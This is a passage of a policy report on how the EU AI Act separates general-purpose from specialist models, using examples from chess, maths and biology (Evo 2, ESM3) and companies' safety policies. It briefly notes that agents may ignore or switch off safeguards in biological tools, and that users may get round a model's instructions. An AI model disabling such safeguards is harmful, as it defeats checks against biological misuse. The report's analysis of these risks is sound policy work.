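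A company can estimate compute in advance, but with a behavioural test it would learn whether it had become a provider only after finishing the model. Someone would also have to decide how often to repeat the test. Cursor, for example, releases updated versions of Composer several times a day, based on how customers respond, and each could differ slightly from the last.

The Commission could combine the two approaches, because the legal test is whether the model has changed significantly and the one-third figure in the guidelines is only indicative. It could keep using compute to sort most cases, and compare behaviour when a small modification seems to have had a large effect or a company above the threshold denies that much has changed. The *General FAQ* would need rewording, because it presents more than a third as the specific condition for becoming a provider.

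Experiments could also show whether a third is the right figure. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend applying one modification method at a time to several models, in different amounts, and measuring how much the models' abilities change. If compute predicted the change well, regulators could derive a compute threshold from the results. The researchers ran no tests themselves and set no threshold for behavioural change, which they regard as a policy decision.

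Cursor has done something similar on a small scale. Its researchers gave a 30-billion-parameter coding model three different amounts of further training on code, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The better a version had become at predicting code, the better it did after the reinforcement learning. But the researchers measured coding performance, so their results cannot show how much training it takes to change a model's other abilities.

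## Chess and mathematics engines

Chess engines were long the standard example of specialist AI. They could beat a world champion but do nothing else, so expert skill at one difficult task was a fair sign of a specialist system. This is no longer true in programming and mathematics, where general models have overtaken specialist systems. Dedicated engines are still well ahead in chess.

### A chess model distilled from Stockfish

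Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a chess model with 270 million parameters. The model is a transformer, the same kind of neural network that chatbots use. It was trained on move scores from Stockfish, a leading chess engine that searches through many possible sequences of moves before choosing one. The researchers took 10 million games from the website Lichess and ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position to estimate the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion scored moves and would have taken a single computer 24 years.

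The model learned to predict these scores without searching. It takes a position and one possible move, and estimates the chance of winning. An ordinary program lists the legal moves, runs the model on each and plays the move with the highest estimate. Almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data, so the model cannot rely on memory. It generalises well to new positions, but only within chess.

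Chess players' ratings usually follow the Elo system, in which the gap between two ratings predicts the result:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁) / 400))

E is the first player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, and R₁ and R₂ are the two players' ratings. A player rated 400 points above the opponent should score about 91%.

The model reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. They also tend to play on in lost positions, where the model sometimes fails to complete the win. People and programs on Lichess rarely play each other, so the two ratings may not be comparable.

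All five tests from the start of this report classify the model as a specialist:

- **How developers made it:** They trained it on one task, with Stockfish's scores as the right answers. The network's design is general, but its training was not.
- **What it outputs:** It produces a win percentage. Another version chooses from a fixed list of 1,968 moves with codes such as "e2e4", which is hardly generating language.
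- **What it can do:** It can only compare chess moves, and it needs another program to tell it which ones are legal. Without that help, its preferred move was legal in just 0.5% of positions from ordinary games, because it had never seen an illegal move in training.
- **What it connects to:** It works with the program that lists legal moves and with Stockfish, which takes over when the game is almost certainly won.
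- **What it is for:** The researchers released it for studying how well a transformer can imitate a search program.

The training compute also supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained for 10 million steps, with 4,096 examples per step and 79 tokens per example, or about 3.2 × 10^12 tokens. By the usual formula, that is about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, a twentieth of the European Commission's threshold. Stockfish's 24 years of work would not count toward this total. But a much larger version of the model would still be a specialist, like the chess model in the Commission's examples.

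General language models could already play chess at the time, though not nearly as well as the specialist. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a model not designed for chess, was rated 1755 against programs. It solved 66.5% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 95.4% for the specialist.

### Contest strategies in programming

A year later, general models were catching up with specialist systems in competitive programming, where contestants write programs to solve difficult puzzles. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three of the company's systems. The first, o1, is a general model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI built the second, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, by training o1 further on programming and adding a strategy designed by OpenAI staff.

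OpenAI's staff split each problem into the subtasks that earn points, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. It also wrote test inputs. Software then grouped the programs that gave identical outputs on those inputs, ranked the groups by likely quality and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtasks.

The third system, o3, was a later general model with more reinforcement learning and no such strategy. It attempted each whole problem 1,024 times, and OpenAI submitted the 50 attempts that had used the most computing power. During training, o3 had learned some of the same tricks on its own, such as writing a slow but simple solution and using it to check the answers of a faster one.

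The table shows the results. Codeforces is a website that hosts programming contests and gives contestants ratings similar to those in chess. A gold medal at the IOI took about 360 points out of 600.

| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 score with 50 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | Not given |
| o1-ioi without the selection strategy | 1807 | 156 (random selection) |
| o1-ioi with the full strategy | 2214 | 213 |
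| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

The hand-built strategy added about 400 points to o1-ioi's Codeforces rating, three times as much as the extra training did. The move to o3 added another 510 points and made the strategy unnecessary.

The comparison shows that a specialist version of one general model can soon fall behind the next general model. It doesn't show that hand-built strategies are useless, because o3 differed from o1-ioi in its training as well as its strategy. The test conditions also differed. While o1-ioi competed live, OpenAI tested o3 after the contest, though it checked that the problems were not in o3's training data.

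Such strategies can still help weaker models. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek et al., 2025) describes how a similar method of grouping and ranking brought gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight general model, to gold-medal level on the 2025 IOI problems. In September 2025, a version of Google's general model Gemini 2.5 reached gold-medal level in the world finals of the main university programming contest. According to *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Breuer, 2025), it solved one problem that no human team solved.

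### Mathematics: from specialist provers to general models

Mathematics went through a similar change between the 2024 and 2025 International Mathematical Olympiads (IMOs). For the 2024 contest, Google DeepMind used two specialist systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a system that writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests possible next steps and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A search program explores the most promising steps, and Lean rejects any that are invalid. AlphaProof learned by trying to prove or disprove statements from a collection of about 80 million, and each success became new training data. When it faces one of the hardest problems, it trains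 again on hundreds of thousands of variations of that problem.

AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model, which can suggest adding a point or line to a diagram, with a program that works out what follows. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh et al., 2025) reports that the system can solve 84% of the geometry problems set at the IMO over 25 years. Like the chess model, its language model has a general design and narrow abilities. The design is based on Gemini, but Google DeepMind trained the model from scratch on artificial geometry problems.

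In 2025, Google DeepMind entered a version of Gemini in the International Mathematical Olympiad with a mode called Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning at once. The table compares 2024 and 2025, using Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) and Luong and Lockhart's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025).

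| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Score out of 42 | 28 (silver, one point below gold) | 35 (gold) |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Form of the problems | Formal language, translated by experts | The official text |
| Time | 19 seconds for geometry, 2–3 days each for the others | Within the 4.5-hour limit |

The problems were different each year, so the scores are not directly comparable, and the changes in time and translation are clearer evidence of progress. The contest's organisers confirmed that Gemini's answers were correct but did not examine the model. Luong and Lockhart mention that it was given extra training on mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions and some general hints about IMO problems. Despite this special preparation, Google planned to offer a version of the model to subscribers of its general assistant.

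By late 2026, general models could do mathematics well beyond the level of school contests. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 97.6% on the revised version of Tier 4, the hardest part of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, compared with 83.0% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which also describes a new result about the gaps between prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best known result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this bound to 240, and Astra then helped to prove a bound of 186.

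Astra is a general-purpose system, though someone who saw only its work on prime numbers might easily take it for a mathematics specialist. It also fills in online forms, prepares slides and writes software, and it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs.

### Specialist products with general models inside

An excellent result in one field is weak evidence about how broad a system's abilities are. Poor results in other fields are better evidence that it is a specialist, so a regulator has to test tasks the seller does not advertise.

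The product's appearance may not help to classify the system either. A service that takes a mathematical statement and returns a proof in Lean could run on a small network like AlphaProof's, or on Astra with instructions to do nothing but prove theorems. Customers would see the same kind of output from both. But Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. If a customer got round the instructions, the Astra version could do far more harm than the other one.

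AlphaProof relied on a general model, Gemini, at three stages. Hubert and colleagues used a version of Gemini to translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into the 80 million Lean statements for training. During the contest, Gemini suggested hundreds of possible answers to problems that required one, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. Gemini also wrote many of the variations for AlphaProof's last-minute training.

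These uses would affect the classification of a commercial version differently. A product that called Gemini for each new problem would contain a general-purpose model, even if its customers received only proofs. The prover would not contain one if Gemini had only helped prepare the training data.

AlphaProof's own network is also harder to classify than the chess model. Before it saw any formal proofs, it trained on computer code and mathematical text. Its encoder processed about 12 trillion tokens and its decoder about 3 trillion. If each has 1.5 billion parameters, this training took about 6 × 1.5 × 10^9 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Lean proofs are computer code, which the European Commission treats as text, so the network would probably meet both of the Commission's conditions for a general-purpose model. To sell it in the EU without the duties for such models, Google would have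 to argue that proving theorems is too narrow a range of tasks. This argument seems good, unless the network has kept wider programming abilities from its early training.

There is also a safety argument for treating some specialist models more lightly. Ruoss and colleagues point out that a model trained to imitate an expert program on one task is unlikely to become much better than that program, so it has little potential to develop unexpected abilities. This argument is weaker for AlphaProof, which learned from its own attempts and could go beyond the human proofs it started with, although Lean limits those attempts to mathematics.

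### Where dedicated engines are still better

Chess is the clearest case in which specialist systems remain stronger. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, another leading engine. These ratings come from a list for computer programs, so they can't be compared directly with Lichess ratings.

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimates ratings of 2201 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the same study, Leela's neural network reached 2987 without its usual search, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026). At 786 points above Gemini, it should score about 99% against it. More recent general models may have narrowed the gap, but they would still be far weaker than Leela with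 search.

General models also differ greatly from one another at chess. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had leading models from early 2026 play 40 games against each opponent. The models received the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves, and lost the game if they gave four illegal answers in a row. Gemini 3 Pro finished 1,089 rating points above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. At that gap, Claude's expected score is equivalent to about one win in 530 games. Claude is still a general-purpose model because it can do other tasks, such as translating a letter or fixing a program, despite being bad at chess.

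Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues did not let the models use tools. A general assistant with access to Stockfish could simply play the engine's moves.

Dedicated chess engines also need much less computing power. Leela's network has only 240 million parameters, and the chess model distilled from Stockfish takes an average of 57 milliseconds to choose a move on one of Google's AI chips. Some specialist geometry methods also need little computing power. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) describes a solver that uses rules of thumb to decide which points to add to a diagram. It solved 28 of 30 IMO geometry problems, and adding points at random was enough to solve 25.

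Specialist systems can require a lot of compute, as AlphaProof shows. With two minutes on one chip per problem, it solved 33.2% of a set of past IMO problems that excluded geometry. It needed an average of 500 chip-days per problem to reach 58.3%. Gemini had a time limit of 4.5 hours, but its compute use can't be compared with AlphaProof's because Google has not said how many chips Gemini used.

Proofs in Lean are easier to check than proofs in ordinary language, which need expert readers. But Lean can confirm only that a proof is valid, not that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. Before the 2024 contest, AlphaProof's translation system produced a correct translation of only 60% of a sample of 50 IMO problems, which is one reason experts translated the contest problems by hand. General models can also write Lean, so a company does not need a specialist model to get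 proofs that a computer can check.

Researchers can also combine the two kinds of model. Bhaskar and colleagues connected Leela's network to SmolLM3, a small general language model, to make Queen, a system that explains its moves in words. They first trained the connection with simple questions about the board, like which pieces could give check, and then showed Queen thousands of explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Finally, they had Queen analyse the positions after its most promising moves, combine the results into a better explanation, and learn from that explanation. After seven rounds of training, Queen's rating had risen from 1782 to 2697, close to that of a typical grandmaster on Lichess.

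Queen is not as strong as Leela's network alone, but it can explain its choices, which Leela cannot. Its chess skill depends heavily on the specialist part. Without Leela's network, the language model had a rating of 514 and lost all 32 of its games, according to Novaknown. Queen looks general if judged by its output, since it writes prose, but it is a chess specialist if judged by its purpose. Under the EU's definition, whether it counts as general-purpose would depend on how many of SmolLM3's other abilities had survived the chess training.

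## AI models trained on biological data

Some AI models can do many tasks within biology, such as predicting a protein's shape, estimating a mutation's effect or designing a new gene, but can't do anything outside it. Scientists use them to develop medicines and vaccines. Security researchers worry that the most capable ones could also help someone make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous. Misclassifying these models could therefore matter much more than misclassifying a chess engine.

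### AlphaFold 3, ESM3 and Evo 2

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. AlphaFold 3, a model from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts these shapes. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. It was trained on structures that scientists had already worked out. A review, *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, explains that the model can also predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. According to another review, *Biomolecular Interaction Prediction*, it is more accurate than specialised tools at several of these predictions. AlphaFold 3 is broader than those tools, but its output is always a structure.

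*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale. The researchers converted each protein's amino acid sequence, its structure and a set of keywords for its function into tokens, hid some at random and trained the model to fill the gaps. A user can therefore supply whatever is known about a protein and have the model complete the rest. ESM3 can predict a protein's structure from its sequence, or suggest a sequence that should fold into a given structure. It can also design a new protein from a few keywords and the positions of some atoms.

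The largest version of ESM3 has 98 billion parameters. EvolutionaryScale trained it on data from 2.78 billion natural proteins, using 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP.

Biohub's *ESM3* describes how the developers tested the model's designs in the laboratory. They gave ESM3 a small part of a natural protein that glows green, made 96 of the proteins it suggested and found a dim one that was unlike any known protein. They used this as the starting point for another 96 designs. The best of these was about as bright as natural glowing proteins, although it differed from its closest known relative at 96 of 229 positions. This is good evidence that ESM3 can design working proteins, at least in a family that biologists have studied closely for decades.

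Evo 2 is an AI model trained on DNA. Its main developer, the non-profit Arc Institute, released it in February 2025, and *Nature* published the research as *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). Like many chatbots, the model learns by predicting the next token, but each token is one of the four chemical letters of DNA. According to *Foundation models in plant molecular biology*, the largest version has 40 billion parameters, was trained on 9.3 trillion letters and can process a million letters at once. Evo 2 can estimate how a mutation will affect an organism and generate new stretches of DNA.

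The previous version, Evo 1, was trained only on the genomes of bacteria and other simple organisms. In an interview with Stanford University (2025), one of the researchers said the team had added the genomes of about 15,000 plants and animals, including humans, but had left out viruses for safety. However, NVIDIA, which worked with Arc on the model, lists bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) among the training data, so the team seems to have included that group.

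The usual formula gives Evo 2's training compute as 6 × 4 × 10^10 × 9.3 × 10^12, or about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. This estimate is rough because Evo 2's design differs from that of the language models the formula was made for.

### Evo 2 under the EU definition

Evo 2 fits much of the definition in Article 3(63) of the AI Act. Its developers trained the model by self-supervision on a very large amount of data. It has 40 billion parameters, far more than the one billion that recital 98 mentions as a sign of generality. Other developers can build it into many products, such as programs for breeding disease-resistant crops or interpreting patients' genetic tests.

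It is less clear whether Arc has placed the model on the market. The Act doesn't apply to models developed and put into service only for scientific research, and it defines making a product available on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. Arc is a non-profit that gives its model away, so it could argue on both grounds that it is outside the rules. That argument would be much weaker for EvolutionaryScale, a company that sold access to the larger versions of ESM3.

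The European Commission's numerical criterion for general-purpose models includes a compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP, and Evo 2 used about 22 times that amount. But Evo 2 produces DNA sequences, which are not on the Commission's list of outputs (language, and images or video made from text). The criterion therefore indicates that Evo 2 is not a general-purpose model.

The remaining step is to consider the exception for models that fail the criterion but are still general enough to meet the definition. The European Commission gives no biological example in this part of its guidelines. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) treats the example of a model of weather or "physical systems" as the closest match. The Commission considers such a model a specialist only if its range of tasks is narrow, so the example does not help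 to decide whether Evo 2's range is narrow.

AlphaFold 3 is easier to classify than Evo 2. It is probably a specialist because it does one kind of job for many kinds of input, like the speech-transcription model in the guidelines. The largest ESM3 model is hard to classify for the same reason as Evo 2. Its training compute exceeds the guidelines' threshold and it performs several tasks, but it doesn't produce ordinary language.

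The smallest version of ESM3 is probably also below the compute threshold, although it is the hardest version to control because anyone can download it. Qureshi and colleagues put its training compute at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, but Hayes and colleagues report that figure for the version with 98 billion parameters, and the smallest has only 1.4 billion. The large model's compute corresponds to training on about 1.8 trillion tokens, counting repeats. Training the small model on the same number of tokens would have taken about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which makes it the version least likely to meet the criterion.

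### Is breadth within biology enough?

In *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (2025), Melissa Hopkins, a health security adviser at Johns Hopkins University, argues that the EU's rules should cover both ESM3 and Evo 2. Hopkins points out that the Commission's criterion refers to models that "generate language" without specifying human language. ESM3 reads and writes sequences of amino acids, whose combinations carry meaning somewhat as words do. The Commission could confirm that such sequences count as language.

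Counting DNA sequences as language is hard to reconcile with the Commission's reason for choosing language as a criterion, which is that models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. A DNA sequence stores information, but a user can't write a prompt in DNA that asks Evo 2 to compare two treatments or plan an experiment. If any meaningful string of symbols counted as language, a chess model's moves would count too, but the Commission treats chess models as not producing language.

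Hopkins's other argument relies on the exception for unusually general models. ESM3 can work with a protein's sequence, structure and function, and users can move between them without retraining it. Qureshi and colleagues list five tasks it can do: generating sequences, predicting structures, finding sequences for a given structure, labelling functions and improving a design step by step. The Act does not specify whether breadth within a single field is enough for the exception.

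It seems better to count a protein model's tasks by what people want from the results than by how the model produces them. A plant breeder looking for useful mutations and a chemist designing an enzyme have different problems, even if the same model helps both. One could describe both uses as the same task, filling in missing information about a protein, but a chatbot also does everything by predicting the next word, and people don't conclude that it has only one use.

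Hopkins also suggests that narrow biological models could qualify as general-purpose because one model's output can serve as another's input. This would make the category far too wide, since other programs can use even a weather model's forecasts as input.

Researchers don't agree on what to call these models either. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* puts ESM3 and Evo 2 in the same "general-purpose" category as the most advanced language models. Of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's database, 253 are fine-tuned versions of another model, and 58 of those build on ESM-2, the predecessor of ESM3. Smith, Rose and colleagues describe biological tools as "narrow but highly capable" in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*. Epoch AI sorted models by their role within biology, so its label does not show that ESM3 and Evo 2 are general-purpose in the AI Act's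 sense.

Whether Evo 2 performs its tasks "competently" is also an open question. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* noted in 2025 that nobody had synthesized any of the genomes it generated and tested them in living cells. Some tests of the sequences it generated may also have measured how well it remembered its training data. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have since used fine-tuned versions of Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design working bacteriophage genomes. This is much stronger evidence of competence, though the fine-tuning contributed to the result.

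Under the current guidelines, the Commission would probably treat Evo 2 as a specialist model, but the wording of the Act also allows it to be considered general-purpose.

Classifying Evo 2 as general-purpose would allow the Commission to designate it as a model with systemic risk, even though its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. Annex XIII of the Act, which lists the criteria for designation, gives biological sequences as an example of a type of input or output. If the Commission designated Evo 2, its developer would have to assess and reduce dangers such as its use in making biological weapons. Without designation, the classification would change little, because Evo 2's open release would exempt it from most of the documentation duties.

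Qureshi and colleagues take that example as a sign that the legislators wanted to cover biological risks. They may be right, although the example would also make sense for a chatbot that can read DNA.

Four remedies have been proposed. The Commission could designate ESM3 under the existing Act, or revise its guidelines to recognise breadth within a field. Legislators could amend the Act to let the Commission designate dangerous models even if they are not general-purpose. The EU could also use other laws, such as its controls on exports with military uses, which do not currently list biological AI models. Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the quickest option and would combine it with new guidelines. Hopkins prefers guidance for the whole class, because case-by-case decisions could miss models that nobody brings to the Commission's attention.

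Amending the AI Act would take longest, but it would address the problem most directly. The proposed amendments are based on the danger the models pose, whereas the other ways of using the Act require someone to argue that a dangerous model is general-purpose before it can be regulated.

### The American threshold for biological models

The United States once had a rule that avoided this difficulty. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies developing certain powerful models to report their training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the government. The order set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations for models in general, but only 10^23 for those trained primarily on biological sequence data.

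The lower figure also appears in the EU's guidelines, but the American order used it to identify one kind of specialist model. The table shows how the two documents differ in their treatment of three models trained with 10^24 FLOP.

| Main training data | US order of 2023 | EU criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Text from the internet | Below the reporting threshold | Indicates general-purpose |
| DNA or protein sequences | Above the reporting threshold | Indicates not general-purpose |
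| Weather records | Below the reporting threshold | Indicates not general-purpose |

The largest ESM3 model used about ten times as much training compute as the biological threshold. President Trump revoked the executive order that set the threshold in January 2025, a month before Arc released Evo 2.

The threshold was lower because a biological model could be hazardous with far less compute than a chatbot, but it would still have missed many tools. Among the models in Epoch AI's database, reported training compute ranges from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI thinks progress depends more on the availability and quality of data than on compute. A small model trained on unusually sensitive data could therefore be more concerning than a large one trained on harmless data.

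Later American policy has focused more on the companies that make DNA to order. A design on a computer is harmless until someone produces it, and these companies can check orders for dangerous sequences. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise the federal framework for this screening. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, recommended that institutions with federal research funding use only suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. It also called for the government to test the most advanced AI systems for biological and other security risks.

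The UK government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. John Halstead, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Smith and colleagues, of the UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, have argued for policies aimed at AI-enabled biological tools themselves. Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that such policies are needed because these tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need a different response.

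The European Commission has proposed a Biotech Act, but Qureshi and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that it was too early to know its effects. In June, supporters of compulsory screening were still arguing for it in an open letter, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) cites.

Screening works the same way whether a design came from a chatbot, Evo 2 or a biologist working without AI, so nobody has to decide which models are general-purpose. But it can't replace every check on the models, because the screening software has to keep up with new kinds of AI-designed sequence.

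None of these measures restores a lower compute threshold for biological models. The thresholds in California, New York and South Korea are about 45 times Evo 2's training compute.

### An index of biological tools

In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), researchers at the policy institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience tried instead to rate individual tools by risk. They defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, vaccine design and experiment automation. They found 1,131 tools from 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced, combining ratings of each tool's capabilities for misuse with ratings of its maturity and availability.

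| Result | Number of tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action case by case | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

At least eight of the 13 red tools were open source. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research.

The 23% figure covers only tools that the team had already selected as advanced, so it is not an estimate of how much biological AI overall is dangerous. The ratings also depend on expert judgement about possible misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* acknowledges that existing assessments are mostly static and describes plans for a continuously updated version.

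Even so, the index shows that regulators could sort biological tools without deciding whether they are general-purpose. A tool can receive a red rating for doing one hazardous job well, and a harmless tool need not receive one just because it is broad. The index also accounts for availability, unlike tests of breadth and compute. Zakaria warns that any fixed set of categories may miss risks at the boundaries, because biological tools and general-purpose AI are becoming harder to separate.

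Few developers of biological models have adopted their own safeguards. Epoch AI counted any documented measure, however weak, and found safeguards for 95% of the advanced language models in its database but only 1.4% of the other models. Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 are among the exceptions, because their developers removed some sequences from the training data. Epoch AI notes that further training can undo this protection once the parameters are public.

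Researchers disagree about how much danger these tools add. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the available research and concluded that neither the language models nor the biological tools of the time posed an immediate risk. It described many of the existing studies as speculative or weak in their methods. Qureshi and colleagues are more worried, judging that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps in a simplified model of a biological attack easier. However, they relied on ESM3's documentation and ran no experiments, and their model of an attack takes little account of practical obstacles such as getting materials and avoiding detection.

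The sceptical review appeared before Evo 2 and the recent improvements in AI agents. Its criticism of the evidence is still useful, but its conclusion about current tools is out of date.

### When a language model operates the tool

Specialist biological tools are often difficult to use. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, explains that users may have to choose the right tool, prepare the data, write short programs and interpret technical results. The need for this expertise has been a barrier to misuse. An AI agent built on a general language model might do much of this work for a user who only describes the goal.

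Lee and colleagues, at RAND, tested agents that were built on seven leading language models and could search the web. They wrote 61 questions about which biological tool to use, and asked each one both as multiple choice, with 53 tools to choose from, and as an open question. Thirty-two of the questions asked only about a tool's function, and many of the models got around 80% of these right. All the models did worse on the other 29, which described a specific goal within a larger project.

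The researchers also gave the agents simple exercises with two tools, one of which was ESM3. In one ESM3 exercise, they had to redesign green fluorescent protein. The agents had to find their way around the software, supply suitable data and run it. They often succeeded, but most were inconsistent, and many failures came from mishandling data or making mistakes while working alone. Giving them more biological information did not reliably help.

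These results suggest that agents can already make biological tools easier to use, but they don't show that a novice could design anything dangerous. Lee and colleagues scored how well the agents carried out the work, but did not make anything in a laboratory or check whether the proteins would function. Companies' closed models also refused many of the requests that involved viruses or other risks, or filters blocked their answers.

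A language model can follow requests in English, which Evo 2 can't, but it may lack Evo 2's biological skills. Together they form a system that can follow ordinary instructions, design DNA and explain its results in prose. By the Commission's reasoning, this would be a general-purpose AI system, even though the part that designs the DNA is probably a specialist model.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two dangers from language model agents that use biological tools. These agents may let more people use abilities that already exist, and they may help experts achieve things that neither the language model nor the tool could do alone. Testing the model and the tool separately could miss both dangers, so the Forum recommends testing them together. It also warns that safeguards inside a biological tool are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore them or switch them off.

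Existing rules address the use of specialist biological tools by language models mainly through obligations on the language model's developer. The EU's code of practice for providers of models with systemic risk lists access to tools, including other AI models, as a source of risk. In California, the largest frontier developers must plan for the risk that their models will contribute to a biological attack, and that contribution could include operating a specialist tool.

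The other parties have far fewer duties. If Evo 2 is a specialist model, its developer does not have to test how agents might use it. A company that connects a language model to a biological tool has no special duties under the AI Act unless the product has a high-risk use, and the Act's list of those uses does not include designing proteins or DNA.

The language model's developer can at least watch for suspicious activity when the model runs on the developer's servers. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to monitor the agent's use of tools and data as well as the conversation, because a harmful project may be visible only across many steps. The developer cannot monitor any of this if someone downloads an open language model and an open biological tool and connects them on a private computer. It may still have had to assess that risk before release, but only if the model was advanced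 enough to fall under the rules.

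## Tools and scaffolding in AI companies' safety policies

In their safety policies, the companies that develop the most advanced models commit to test them for abilities that could lead to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The policies also describe the safeguards the companies will add if they find such abilities. The policies began as voluntary commitments, but California now requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow such a policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the companies' policies as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

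A company that tests a model has to decide which tools and scaffolding to give it. A model that is harmless in a plain chat window may be dangerous with a code runner, a browser and a scaffold that lets it work for days. The five policies below differ in their requirements for tools and scaffolding in tests, and in whether they apply to specialist models.

### Which models the policies cover

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still lists it as current on a web page updated on 2 December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is in its second version. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, but OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that it remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. Microsoft published its *Frontier Governance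 Framework* in February 2025.

| Company | What brings a model within scope | Is a specialist model covered? | Must tests include tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public release, or certain serious risks from internal use | Yes, as written, if released publicly | No explicit rule |
| OpenAI | A plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of ability, including as an agent | Possibly | Scaffolding yes; fine-tuning depends on the release |
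| Google DeepMind | Significant generality and high-impact capabilities | Normally no | Scaffolding yes; fine-tuning not named |
| Meta | Frontier AI that could contribute to listed catastrophes | Probably not | Yes, depending on the release |
| Microsoft | Being among its most capable models, judged by general abilities | Unlikely | Yes |

Google DeepMind's definition of a frontier model comes closest to the legal ones. The model must "display significant generality", be able to perform "a wide range of distinctive tasks" and have high-impact capabilities, which closely follows the wording of the AI Act and California's SB 53. Its general abilities must also be near or above those of Google's other models. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind helped to develop, would fall outside this definition because it only predicts structures. The company may also run a preliminary check on models behind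 the frontier to see whether they need a full assessment. This could catch an unexpectedly capable small general model, but nothing in the framework indicates that the check is meant for specialist models.

Microsoft also treats general abilities as early signs of dangerous capabilities. It screens its most capable models with benchmarks for abilities such as scientific reasoning, software engineering and tool use, and assesses a model more deeply if it shows these signs. A protein-design model would do badly on nearly all of these benchmarks, so the screening would probably miss it even if its designs were hazardous.

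OpenAI's framework instead starts from dangerous abilities, which it tracks in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It applies to new or updated releases that might plausibly reach a threshold in one of these areas, and it counts agents separately from models. A model doesn't need to be good at many tasks to be covered, so OpenAI would have a reason to test a new model even if it could only design pathogens.

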